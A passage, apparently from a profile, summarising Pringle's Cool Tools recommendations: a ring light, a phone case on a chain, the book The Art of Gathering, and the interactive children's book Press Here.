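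Pringle is more relaxed and more specific in her interview with Cool Tools, a website and podcast whose guests recommend things they find useful. The first of her four choices was a $250 ring light, a doughnut-shaped lamp for recording video. It replaced a box of lights that she guessed weighed over 60 pounds. She had once dropped the box on her foot at an airport, then got through the flight, the interview and the trip home with what she was pretty sure was a broken toe.

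Her second choice was a $22 phone case on a chain. Pringle said she always had a device on her for work and felt conflicted about it. One afternoon she couldn't find her phone and decided she could do without screens for a while. Three hours later she found it in the toilet. The chain keeps the phone out of toilets and sandboxes and leaves a parent's hands free, but it also makes it harder to get the time away from the phone that she had been looking forward to.

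She also recommended *The Art of Gathering*, a book about how people meet, because she believed technologists should think harder about why people get together and what they aren't getting from it. She had spent years studying the worlds inside video games, and she particularly liked the idea of designing an event, such as a dinner party, as a world that will exist only once.

The last was *Press Here*, a paper children's book. The first page has a yellow dot and an instruction to press it, and the next page has two dots. Later, clapping makes the dots bigger and turning the book upside down makes them fall to the bottom of the page. Pringle called the design "really, really clever", and said the book could sit on an adult's coffee table. Like *Avatar Secrets*, it has a fixed story that continues whatever the reader touches, but a child who has just pressed the first dot will probably think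 that made the second one appear.
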